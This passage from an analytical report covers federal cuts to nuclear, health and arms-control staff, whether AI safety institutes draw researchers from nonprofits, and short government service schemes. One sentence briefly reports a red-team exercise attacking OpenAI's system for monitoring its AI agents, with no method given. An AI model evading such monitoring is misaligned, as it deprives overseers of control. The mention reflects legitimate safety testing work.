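| Energy | 19.0% | 34.3% | 4,301 | 2,062 |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 24.3% | 33.6% | 17,007 | 9,643 |
| CDC, part of HHS | 27.2% | 35.9% | 2,609 | 1,274 |
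| Commerce | 21.0% | 28.1% | 8,010 | 4,692 |
| Defense | 14.1% | 14.4% | 162,899 | 118,196 |

Dismissals account for little of the difference in departure rates between probationary staff and the workforce as a whole. Across the eleven departments and agencies that GAO examined, 19% of probationary staff left, compared with 15% of all staff. In each group, about 18% of those who left did so involuntarily, which is roughly 3.4% of probationary staff and 2.7% of all staff. Most of the others resigned or retired, though some may have done so because they expected to be dismissed.

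The number of Energy Department employees on probation fell by half over the year. Only about half of that drop came from people leaving the department. The rest came from people who finished probation or moved off it in other ways, while a hiring freeze kept the department from replacing most of them. An agency that stops recruiting for a year will be short of experienced staff several years later, even if it dismisses nobody.

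### NNSA's dismissals and furlough

On 13 February 2025 NNSA sent dismissal notices to staff on probation, and late the next day it withdrew most of them. Senator Edward Markey asked about 350 dismissals, while the Energy Department claimed fewer than 50, mostly of administrative and clerical staff, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. NNSA (2025) told Markey that it had sent 177 notices and that 27 people had lost their jobs. It had withdrawn the other 150 notices, and those employees were back at work within a week.

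The Energy Department's description fits the 27 fairly well, but not the 177. Of the 27, two were engineers, ten were programme analysts, and most of the rest worked in finance, personnel, public relations or administration.

NNSA said it made the dismissals to support the President's commitment to a smaller, more accountable government, not to reach a particular number of staff. It also said it had assessed each post for its immediate effect on national security and public safety. But it withdrew 85% of the notices, most of them a day after sending them, so either the assessment was poor or the agency did much of it afterwards.

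NNSA struggled to recall the dismissed staff because they had lost their government email accounts and it did not have their personal contact details, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear agency struggles to contact fired employees* (2025). Jill Hruby, who had run NNSA under President Biden, predicted that they would probably never work for the government again. She told reporters that the clearances and training for such posts can take 18 months or longer, TribLive reported. Her prediction was wrong in the short term, since 150 returned, but it is unclear how many stayed.

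NNSA may have lost more people to deferred resignation than to the dismissals. By 20 February, 153 employees had asked to leave under the programme. NNSA had obtained exemptions for 503 posts, most of them held by the federal agents who transport nuclear weapons. It could not refuse individual requests from anyone else, so it could keep a rare expert only by getting an exemption for that whole category of post.

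The October furlough was much larger. Congress had failed to pass a budget, and on 20 October NNSA sent home about 1,400 people, or 80% of its federal workforce. Another 375 stayed at work (Salem, 2025, *NNSA furloughs 80% of workforce, focus on keeping Pantex and Y-12 open*). The agency had never furloughed federal staff before, and it could pay its contractors only until the end of the month (Nuclear News, 2025, *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month*). An Energy Department spokesman said the department had "no choice" and had stretched its funds as long as it could (KION).

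Twenty-six members of the House asked in a letter why the furlough was necessary when NNSA had avoided one in previous shutdowns (quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2025). The comparison is a little unfair, because Congress had already funded the Energy Department before the long shutdown of 2018–19.

The 2025 shutdown ended on 12 November, so no NNSA employee was furloughed for much more than three weeks. The agency lost at most about 90 person-years of work. Contractors could keep building and maintaining weapons for a while, but most of the federal staff who check that work were furloughed.

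The furlough figures also show that NNSA had about 1,775 federal staff by then, roughly 225 fewer than in 2024 if both counts cover the same groups. The 27 dismissals and 153 requests to resign could account for 180 of that difference. In April 2026, NNSA planned to hire 100 people, which would replace less than half of a loss that size.

### The Health Department, CDC and ASPR

On 1 April 2025 HHS sent layoff notices to about 10,000 people, including 2,400 at CDC, according to the medical news site Consultant360. HHS told them the layoffs were "necessary to reshape the workforce" and did not directly reflect on their performance, BioPharma Dive reported. The department expected to save $1.8 billion a year, according to MichBio. A spokesman later defended the cuts to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, calling the old department "bloated, inefficient, and disconnected" from the public.

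HHS had 75,134 employees at the end of 2025, 19% fewer than a year earlier. CDC had shrunk by 24%, to 9,769, even though HHS reinstated about 200 CDC staff within days in April and reversed another 700 CDC layoffs in October. EHN's *Federal health agencies gutted as thousands of scientists and regulators forced out* reports that ProPublica counted more than 3,000 scientists among the people HHS lost. Many of them worked on subjects such as smoking, HIV or mental health, so these totals are a poor measure of the loss in biodefence.

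ASPR, the emergency preparedness agency, did better in some respects than it had expected. The plan to move it into CDC had still not taken effect in April 2026, when an acting head signed the *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), a budget request for ASPR as a separate agency. The budget for BARDA, its medicines arm, rose from $1,015 million to $1,050 million that year (ASPR, 2026).

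During the October shutdown, HHS sent layoff notices to several groups of ASPR staff. Some had top-secret clearances and worked with intelligence agencies on pandemics and weaponised pathogens. Others organised biodefence drills or monitored data on outbreaks for the department's operations centre. Powers Health (2025) attributed this account to current and former officials. The HHS spokesman would not discuss particular offices but said each division had judged the posts non-essential.

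Congress then ordered agencies to reinstate people laid off during the shutdown, and the agencies withdrew more than 3,600 layoff notices, according to News From The States. The ASPR notices fell within the dates the law covered, so most of the people who received them probably kept their jobs after about a month of uncertainty. It is unclear how many had already found other work.

Staff who stayed at HHS now need a senior official's approval for every contract, which employees told Healthcare Dive can add weeks or months. An ASPR contracting specialist said the new procedures were "effectively ending our ability to do our jobs". This matters a great deal at BARDA because it works mainly through contracts. HHS says the reviews cut waste and keep spending in line with its priorities.

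ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would also cut BARDA's budget by 38%, to $654 million. Part of this cut may be an accounting change, because the same request adds $317 million for pandemic preparedness and biodefence and creates a separate $290 million budget for managing programmes.

### Arms-control staff at the State Department

The State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers (career diplomats) on 11 July 2025, three days after the Supreme Court allowed the layoffs. With resignations, nearly 3,000 people were due to leave, according to Bloomberg's *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025). Kimball (2025) reported in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced the reorganisation in April as a remedy for "bloated bureaucracy" that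 wasted scarce resources.

The number of arms-control specialists among them is unknown. According to the office of Rep. John Garamendi, members of Congress asked Rubio for that number and a list of the lost expertise, citing reports that the department had removed senior experts in nuclear testing, verification, multilateral diplomacy and chemical weapons.

The State Department eliminated its entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025). In The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), Mark Goodman, a scientist who retired from the department in March 2025, says it also closed an office that coordinated policy on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes. He warns that nobody with enough experience remains to guide American work in the UN's disarmament bodies. The United States was still taking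 part in that work in February 2026, when Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno addressed the Conference on Disarmament.

Another office, which runs programmes against weapons of mass destruction, survived because Congress had created it by law and the department could not abolish it. But the layoffs removed almost all its working-level federal staff, a dismissed adviser on chemical and biological weapons wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The adviser had a doctorate in physical science, more than eight years at the department and a permanent post, yet people still on probation in equivalent offices kept their jobs. Who was laid off depended on where they worked, and seniority and skill gave little protection.

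The State Department also largely eliminated its offices for science cooperation and for critical and emerging technology, whose staff included AI specialists and scientists with doctorates, a former official told Nextgov (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025). The cyber bureau had expected to take on these people. The department created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers malicious uses of AI, but it is unclear how many specialists from those offices work there.

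In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) told the Senate that the old arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus were often at odds and that merging them was overdue. He credited the new bureau with completing civil nuclear cooperation negotiations with five partners, more than doubling visa refusals to protect sensitive technology, and sending over 100 diplomatic requests to stop shipments that could help other states build illicit missiles.

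These results suggest that the merged bureau can still do a lot of nonproliferation work. They are weaker evidence of its ability to verify and negotiate treaties, the skills that members of Congress feared losing, because the administration has not yet had a new nuclear treaty to negotiate in detail. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. DiNanno argues that it could not be extended and no longer served American interests. If he gets the broader agreement he wants, his department will need people who know how inspections work.

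Court cases and Congress delayed some departures but prevented few. Most of the civil servants left in September 2025. The diplomats were entitled to 120 days' notice, and the law that ended the shutdown paused all layoffs until 30 January 2026. The State Department tried to dismiss the diplomats in December anyway, but a federal judge, Susan Illston, blocked the dismissals. In January she clarified that the department did not have to cancel the original July notices, according to Government Executive's *After confusion, State will move forward with hundreds of layoffs* (2026).

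The department finally dismissed more than 200 diplomats and about 20 civil servants in May 2026, according to the government employees' union AFGE. The union complains that the department was hiring other people for the same work at the time. If so, the cuts may have reduced experience more than headcount.

### The dismissals at NIST

In February 2025 NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 people on probation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025). That would have been about 15% of its staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the plan would gut the US AI institute. This was plausible because the institute was barely a year old, so many of its staff must have been on probation.

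NIST dismissed 73 people on 3 March. Of these, 42 worked on semiconductor subsidies and none were technical staff, unnamed sources told Axios (2025). The AI institute survived. The dismissals were part of the government-wide reduction, and NIST does not seem to have given a separate reason for choosing these 73. It is unclear whether any of them returned.

The threat of mass dismissals at NIST may still have done harm. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that the dismissals would undermine the government's AI capacity and delay Trump's own plans for the technology. NIST kept its technical staff, so his argument now applies mainly to recruitment. A researcher with an offer from an AI company has reason to hesitate before taking a job that the government nearly abolished.

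The courts did little for probationary staff in general. The Supreme Court suspended early orders to reinstate them at several agencies. In September 2025 a federal court in California ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had no authority to make other agencies dismiss people, but the ruling came seven months after most of the dismissals, and the government appealed.

### Where the leavers went

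Whether a dismissal hurts the field depends partly on where the specialist goes next. In the earlier invented example, a researcher reduces risk by 6 units in a two-year government post and could reduce it by 10 at a nonprofit. If the government dismisses her on her first day, nobody replaces her and she leaves the field, the field loses 6 units. If she instead immediately fills a nonprofit vacancy that would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains 4.

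There is only fragmentary evidence about which of these happened more often. Healthcare Dive found that some former HHS employees described a job market "saturated" with people like themselves, and that others retired early. State health departments and nonprofits were natural places for them to go, but federal grant cuts forced many of those employers to lay off staff too. An expert told CIDRAP that the federal health agencies normally train people who later lead state and local departments or move to companies. In 2025 the government cut both the training posts and some of the jobs they lead to.

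Arms-control specialists had even fewer alternatives. According to the Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?*, the administration withdrew grants from outside researchers in their field at the same time. Goodman has a non-resident fellowship at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, but such fellowships rarely pay a full salary, so they suit a retired official better than one in mid-career.

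The diplomats' association surveyed laid-off members after the July cuts, and 194 of the 246 replied. But The Foreign Service Journal's *The Myth of Merit* (2025) published the results while most of those members were still on the payroll, too early to show where they would end up. The survey also left out civil servants, who hold much of the department's knowledge of past treaties.

AI specialists probably found new work most easily. Axios noted that companies want people with their skills, which also makes them harder for the government to rehire. Nuclear engineers can move to the laboratories' contractors, where their clearances are valuable, though nobody has published how many did.

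The cuts also affected the diplomats who stayed. John Dinkelman, the head of the diplomats' association, estimated that about a quarter of the diplomatic service had gone, and said that officers now chose posts for job security, according to Connecticut Public (2025). These officers may avoid small specialist teams, such as the one for multilateral nuclear affairs, because the next reorganisation could close them.

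### Depending on one employer

Nuclear verification in the United States is close to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer. Almost all the work is for the federal government, whether specialists work at the State Department, a weapons laboratory or a university with a federal grant, so one administration can shrink most of the field at once. People who lose jobs in industry can often do the same work for a competitor, but no other American employer negotiates arms-control treaties.

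When a government is the dominant employer in a field, cutting staff without analysing the effects may also leave the rest of the field with nowhere else to get the lost expertise, whereas a company that did this would mainly harm itself. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the Defense Department shed about 10% of its civilian staff in 2025 without consistently analysing the effect on its operations.

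Defenders of public employment can argue that government jobs are still steadier than the alternatives. Even in 2025, an exceptionally bad year, 15% of staff left the agencies GAO examined. The closest industry figure is around 60% a year, though temporary workers inflate it. A researcher on a two-year grant has to find new funding every two years, and a start-up can close without congressional approval. Few private employers would have kept the laid-off diplomats on the payroll for almost ten months.

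The reply is convincing for long-serving staff and for the nuclear contractors' employees, whom the federal dismissals and resignation offers did not cover. It is weaker for new recruits, a third of whom left the Energy Department in one year, counting newly promoted managers. Staff can also keep their pay but have no work to do. A senior HHS official put on leave in April 2025 was still receiving full pay a year later to watch Netflix and play golf, the official told Healthcare Dive.

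## Whether government institutes drew staff away from nonprofit and research groups

When the UK government began hiring AI safety researchers in 2023, few people had done this work, and most of them already had jobs at AI companies, universities or small nonprofits. Its institute has since hired over 100 technical staff, including some senior people from those employers. There is little sign that the nonprofits shrank as a result. METR, the nonprofit evaluator with the best public record, grew over the same period, though it might have grown faster without a government competitor. AI companies pay far more than the institutes and probably hire more of the people nonprofits want.

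### The displacement argument

Suppose only 100 people know how to test frontier models, and all of them have jobs. If a government opens an institute and fills its 20 posts from this group, other employers lose 20 people. They can offer higher pay to win them back, but this only moves the vacancies to another employer, because there are still only 100 testers. Higher pay may eventually persuade more people to learn the work, so the argument that institutes draw staff away from other groups is strongest in an institute's first few years.

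Economists call such a supply of labour "inelastic", meaning that it changes little when pay rises. Most American research spending goes on salaries, so if the number of scientists barely changes, much of any increase in spending raises their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect using data on scientists' and engineers' wages from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households.

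Goolsbee found that federal research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He calculated that the usual estimates of how well research policy works may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore this rise in pay.

A small pay rise can cause such a large error. In a hypothetical case, if a government raises its research budget by 10%, spends the whole budget on salaries, and pay rises by 3%, it gets only 6.8% more work (1.10 ÷ 1.03). A forecast of 10% would overstate the gain by 47%. Companies that receive no government money also have to pay 3% more, so on a fixed budget they can employ about 3% fewer researchers. Goolsbee concluded that public spending crowds out private research in this way.

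The differences between occupations make his explanation more convincing. Postrel reports in *Rerouting the pork barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did little defence work and didn't get the pay rises. If a strong economy had caused the rises, these engineers should have benefited too.

Supporters of public research often cite evidence that it encourages private research. *Five free market myths about increasing federal research funding* (2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, quotes a review of over 60 articles in which the economists Cockburn and Henderson said they knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found public science to have a negative effect in the life sciences. ITIF also cites a World Bank paper which found that government funding increases investment in research. Goolsbee could still be right, since companies may spend more on research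 partly because researchers cost more. A test for displacement therefore has to count researchers or adjust spending for changes in their pay.

### How far Goolsbee's finding applies to AI safety

The supply of junior AI safety researchers can probably grow faster than that of physicists, because a physicist needs a doctorate, while a good software engineer may be able to run useful evaluations within months.

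Senior researchers are much scarcer, and their supply grows slowly because experience takes years to gain. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate from industry insiders that the AI research scientists companies compete for most numbered fewer than 1,000 worldwide. Goolsbee's assumption of a nearly fixed supply fits senior researchers well, and an institute needs some of them to supervise its other staff.

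Pay is a weaker channel for displacement here than in Goolsbee's study, because the UK institute pays technical staff at most about $195,000. OpenAI advertised a safety research post at $295,000 to $445,000 in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. METR advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and promises base pay "competitive with top AI labs". Companies are therefore much more likely than the institute to have pushed up pay.

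The institute's low pay could still mean that it competes for staff more with nonprofits than with companies. Someone who gives up most of a company salary to work on AI safety in government might otherwise have joined a nonprofit for the same reason. Wage data would not show this displacement, because the institute can hire that person without anyone making a higher offer.

A government can also try to increase the supply of specialists. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised American policymakers for subsidising the demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them. The UK institute adds to demand by hiring specialists and to supply by funding grants that bring in people from other subjects.

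### Who moved where

Paul Christiano made the best-known move from a nonprofit to an institute. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems behave as intended, and in April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US institute. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists four other appointments made at the same time. Adam Russell came from the University of Southern California and Rob Reich from Stanford, while Mara Quintero Campbell and Mark Latonero had worked elsewhere in government.

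Christiano's move took ARC's founder but nobody from METR, because ARC's evaluation team had become METR, a separate nonprofit, in December 2023. The replacement share, r, is probably low in his case, since few people could take over a research programme he had largely designed. In 2023, while still at ARC, he had advised the British Taskforce part-time as a member of its board. This gave the British government some of his expertise, and ARC lost much less than it did when he left.

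Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in September 2023 that some of its researchers had experience at AI safety groups. It named two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, and a university group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Others had experience at Microsoft or DeepMind. The Taskforce didn't say how many had experience at each, and "experience" could mean a past internship or a job someone left to join the government.

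The table shows some of the moves that are public, including several described earlier.

| Other employer | Into the UK institute | Into the US institute | Out of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence) | Paul Christiano (ARC) | Peter Wallich (Constellation Institute), Antony Declercq (RAND Europe) |
| AI companies | Jade Leung (OpenAI), Geoffrey Irving (Google DeepMind) | Collin Burns (formerly Anthropic; removed after four days) | Matt Clifford (Anthropic; an adviser, not an employee) |
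| Universities | Yarin Gal (Oxford; kept his post), Nitarshan Rajkumar (paused his PhD), Xander Davies (after Harvard) | Adam Russell (Southern California), Rob Reich (Stanford) | Jade Leung (Stanford; part-time, still the institute's vice-chair) |
| Rest of government | Oliver Ilott, Adam Beaumont | Mara Quintero Campbell, Mark Latonero | Adam Beaumont (GCHQ) |

The people in the table are not a representative sample, because governments rarely announce junior appointments as they do senior ones, and most people leave without publicity. The table therefore exaggerates the share of recruits who already had important jobs and probably understates how many people left. It can show that people moved in both directions between the institutes and nonprofits, but the equal totals of two in and two out mean very little.

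Clifford was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds research. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), he left ARIA in September 2026 after joining Anthropic, and MPs wanted to know how the conflict of interest had been cleared. Such moves can make an institute's advice look less independent even when it loses no researchers.

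### Whether the nonprofits shrank

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR began in 2022 as a team within ARC and had about 35 employees by the summer of 2026. In November METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. METR therefore grew during the same years as the UK institute, which has at least four times as many technical staff.

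METR still can't hire as many people as it wants. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the main limit was talent, not money. She would ideally make the team many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised $71 million in commitments over six months, enough to pay 35 people its top advertised salary for four years if it had no other expenses.

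Barnes described a general shortage of researchers and did not single out government hiring. But losing even a few recruits to the institute could matter to a group as small as METR. If 10 of the institute's 100 technical staff had joined METR instead, METR would have 45 people rather than 35, or 29% more. In practice, some of them would not have wanted to move to California, and others would have joined different groups.

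METR's recent hires suggest that it can find people outside existing safety groups. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says it recruited from leading PhD programmes, gave some contractors permanent jobs and hired a nonprofit founder. It has also attracted people from companies, including Joe Benton from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*.

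Nonprofits also recruit from one another. Ryan Greenblatt, previously chief scientist at Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit, is now on METR's technical staff. His move may have hurt Redwood more than losing several junior researchers to government would have.

Redwood is still active. In October 2026, a Redwood employee and a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, endorses UK AISI's alignment research in a statement on the institute's website. This suggests that he doesn't see the institute mainly as a rival, though it doesn't prove that Redwood has no trouble hiring.

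Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would be a better case to study. It started in London in 2023, the same year as the institute, and looks for similar staff in the same city. Without yearly figures for Apollo's staff and vacancies, outsiders can't tell whether the institute slowed Apollo's growth.

AI companies are much larger competitors for safety researchers than the US institute. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and similar companies employ hundreds of people in the United States on alignment, safety and security, according to *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), by the legal research group LawAI. The US institute has at most 66 staff in total.

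### Grants to outside researchers

The UK institute also funds safety researchers elsewhere. Its Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and shortlisted 101, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. Recipients can also get computing power, as well as advice from the institute's researchers.

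The government provided only part of this money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments. Some of them might have paid for alignment research anyway, so the project may have added less than £27 million in new funding. But it also saved funders the work of finding and assessing 800 proposals.

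Some of the grants bring new people into the field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. These researchers keep their university posts, so no safety group has to replace them, though their other research in economics or physics may suffer.

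Other grants could also draw staff away from safety groups, even though the government isn't hiring them itself. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop an AI system that is easier to inspect and less likely to act on its own. If it uses the money to hire someone from another safety group, that group loses a staff member just as it would if the government had hired them. The project's list of grant recipients is therefore weaker evidence that it brought new people into the field than a list of the people those recipients hired would be.

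If each researcher cost £150,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, £27 million would pay for 180 person-years of work, almost two years' output from a technical staff of 100. If a third of that work came from people new to the field, the grants would add 60 person-years. This gain may be temporary, because grants end and the institute can't promise a steady supply of them. In February it said applications for another round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute does expect to offer other academic grants.

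Barnes's claim that talent is scarcer than money can be true despite the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants if the field has many people who could do a research project part-time but few who could run a difficult evaluation at METR. Some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak, too.

### Contracts and free software

Governments also pay nonprofits directly. METR lists the UK institute among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so government funding is more useful to it than to a group with no such rule.

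Work for a government can also take up a nonprofit's staff time without anyone changing jobs. The European AI Office needed tests of whether AI models manipulate people. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month task force to develop measurements for the office, and funded similar work at FAR.AI, another research nonprofit. Paying for work that a regulator needed may have been a very good use of private donors' money, but it left researchers at both nonprofits with less time for anything else.

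The UK institute's free software helps outside groups without taking staff time away from them. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, which lets researchers give a model instructions and tools, hold long conversations with it and use a second model to grade its answers. It added dozens of ready-made tests that November, according to UK AISI's list of announcements. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world used Inspect and the institute's related tools, but he did not say how many users they had.

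The value of such software depends heavily on how many outside researchers use it. If 200 of them each saved two weeks a year, they would gain about nine person-years of work. If 2,000 did, the gain would be close to 90 person-years, almost as much as the institute's technical staff work in a year. These savings belong in G, the risk reduction that government staff achieve, because the institute's engineers make them possible. Nonprofits help governments in the same way. METR has released Hawk, its own software for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it.

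### Biosecurity and nuclear policy

Small nonprofits in biosecurity and nuclear policy have lost staff to government for much longer. In 2021 Beth Cameron, who ran the biosecurity programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, left for the National Security Council. Jaime Yassif, who already worked at the Initiative, later took over the programme. An internal successor who knows the work can keep r high for the programme, but someone then has to do the successor's old job.

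American nonprofits can expect to lose some staff when a new president takes office, because each new president fills thousands of political posts and many of the candidates work at think tanks. Alexandra Bell, for example, left an arms-control nonprofit for the State Department in 2021 and now runs the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The AI institutes' hiring depends less on elections, so nonprofits have a harder time planning for it.

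How easily a nonprofit can replace someone also depends on whether it is short of money or people. Nuclear policy groups are often short of money. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of their largest private funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, and the US government withdrew grants from outside researchers in 2025. When an analyst leaves such a group, it can use her salary to hire a successor, and some of the arms-control experts whom the State Department laid off could do the job. Unless the group uses the money to cover a deficit, r should be fairly high.

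METR has the opposite problem. It has the money to hire more people but can't find enough of them, so losing a researcher would leave it with another vacancy it couldn't fill. Even a successor found quickly would probably have filled one of its other vacancies anyway. For the field, r would be close to zero until the supply of researchers grew. The same government job offer could therefore do more harm to METR than to a poorer nuclear group, even if the two recruits were equally good.

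### How much displacement would outweigh the gains

The evidence suggests that r is high for recent graduates and low for experienced evaluators and founders of research groups. It is much less informative about P, what recruits would have achieved elsewhere. METR's willingness to pay $503,000 shows that it values a senior researcher highly, but part of that sum reflects what companies pay.

An institute can still benefit the field even if some of its recruits come from groups that can't replace them. In the earlier invented example, with r = 0.2, recruiting a nonprofit researcher produced a net loss of 1 unit. Recruiting someone who would otherwise have worked outside the field (P = 0) produces a net gain of 7, assuming the same results in government. On those numbers, the institute does more harm than good only if more than seven eighths of its recruits come from such groups. If each person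 reduces risk by 3 units in government instead of 6, a nonprofit recruit produces a net loss of 4 and a newcomer a net gain of 4, so the limit falls to half.

It seems unlikely that half of the UK institute's technical staff left nonprofits that couldn't replace them, if only because the nonprofits are so small. METR has about 35 people, and taking 50 people from groups of that size would have closed at least one of them. But if safety teams at AI companies reduce risk, people like Leung and Irving count as losses too, and the total could be much higher.

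The institutes could settle much of this by publishing anonymous annual figures on how many recruits came from each kind of employer and what work they did there. Nonprofits could record how long their vacancies last, where their new staff come from, and which employers candidates chose instead. Records of rejected offers would be especially useful because they would include people a nonprofit tried to hire but who never worked there, and so never left a vacancy.

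Pay data would be harder to interpret. A study like Goolsbee's could check whether evaluators' pay rose faster than other AI researchers' pay as the institutes grew, but companies were hiring more safety staff in the same years, which could also have raised evaluators' pay. The UK institute's extra £120 million offers a better test. If the institute draws people away from nonprofits, groups in London should take longer to fill posts as it expands, while groups in Berkeley should see much less change. Researchers would also have to account for how many people AI companies hire in each city.

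## Short government service as training or as loss

A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a government post may come back after two years, perhaps better at her old job. According to the New York Times feature on the UK institute's red team, some staff at the institute call their work a "tour of duty", meaning that they expect to leave after a few years. Tours of duty attract people who would never accept a government career, and they train others who later work elsewhere in the field. The employer also loses a lot of working time while new people learn the job. The best evidence comes from the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year programme at CDC, the US public health agency. It suggests that short service works well as training when permanent staff do the teaching, but short service is a riskier way to staff a whole organisation.

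### The forms of short service

| Scheme | Length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute, posts advertised in 2024 | 18–24 months | the government |
| Loan under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | up to 2 years, renewable for 2 more | the agency, the home employer or both |
| DARPA programme manager | usually 3–5 years | the government, sometimes with a home employer |
| AAAS science policy fellowship | 1 year, often renewable in agencies | the agency, or scientific societies and donors |
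| Horizon fellowship | up to 2 years | private donors |
| NNSA graduate fellowship | 1 year | NNSA, through a national laboratory |
| Epidemic Intelligence Service | 2 years | mainly the government |
| Chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) | 7 years at most | member states |

DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) required candidates for the UK institute to be available for at least 12 months, a shorter period than the institute's contracts allowed. Civil servants could join on loan from other departments after agreeing the grade at which they would return. DSIT also suggested that people who did not meet its nationality rules could join on secondment from their employer or a third party.

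When an agency borrows a specialist under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, it negotiates with the home employer over who pays the salary. The specialist has a job to return to, which makes a short stay much less risky. During the loan, they must follow the main federal conflict-of-interest laws.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, has about 100 programme managers. Each designs a research programme, chooses outside teams to carry it out and stops funding the ones that fail. The agency limits how long they stay so that new managers bring new ideas and have less reason to protect old projects.

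Since 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists and engineers, most of them with doctorates, as fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, does the same for people who know about AI or biotechnology. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory runs NNSA's graduate fellowship and employs the fellows, who work in NNSA's offices. Many nuclear specialists start their careers this way.

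### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

CDC founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service in 1951, partly because officials feared a biological attack during the Korean War. The service trains doctors, scientists, veterinarians and nurses to investigate outbreaks. Recruits, called officers, take a course of about four weeks and then join a team at CDC or a health department. Experienced supervisors, many of them former officers, guide their work.

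Officers do useful work while they learn. Each must take part in a field investigation, evaluate a system for monitoring disease, analyse public health data and present the results. In 2025, for example, officers helped Texas investigate a measles outbreak and helped Alabama investigate severe reactions, some fatal, to an injected antibiotic (CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026)).

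The programme has 4,175 alumni, but its intake fell from about 79 officers a year between 2009 and 2017 to 47 in 2025 and 40 in 2026. Applications also fell, from an average of 487 a year to 274 for the 2026 class. A third of the earlier applicants were foreign nationals, so a drop in foreign applications could explain part of the fall.

The best long-term evidence comes from *Survey of Graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service*. In the early 1990s, Thacker, Mayberry and colleagues sent questionnaires to 259 people who had joined the service between 1970 and 1988, and 234 replied. About 71% still worked in epidemiology, some of them two decades after joining.

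The survey included every graduate from an ethnic minority but only a random fifth of the others. The random sample better represents where most graduates worked. In that sample, 35% worked at CDC and 17% elsewhere in government, while 22% treated patients, 18% worked at universities and 3% worked in industry. Almost half had therefore left government, but many were still in the field.

Moolenaar and Thacker (2004), in *Evaluation of field training in the epidemic intelligence service*, looked at the first jobs of 430 officers from the classes of 1991 to 1996. Of those who trained at a state or local health department, 27% took their first job at one, compared with 7% of those who trained at CDC headquarters.

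A later study, *Characterizing the Role of International Graduates of the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Temate-Tiagueu, Winquist and colleagues, 2023), covers only officers who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It combined personnel records with exit surveys, and counted CDC as an officer's first employer only if the officer stayed for at least six months after the programme, which excluded people who were just finishing a project. Of the 78 officers with data, 65 stayed at CDC and spent a median of 5.2 years there, including the two years of training. That estimate allows for the 32 people who had not yet left when the data ended.

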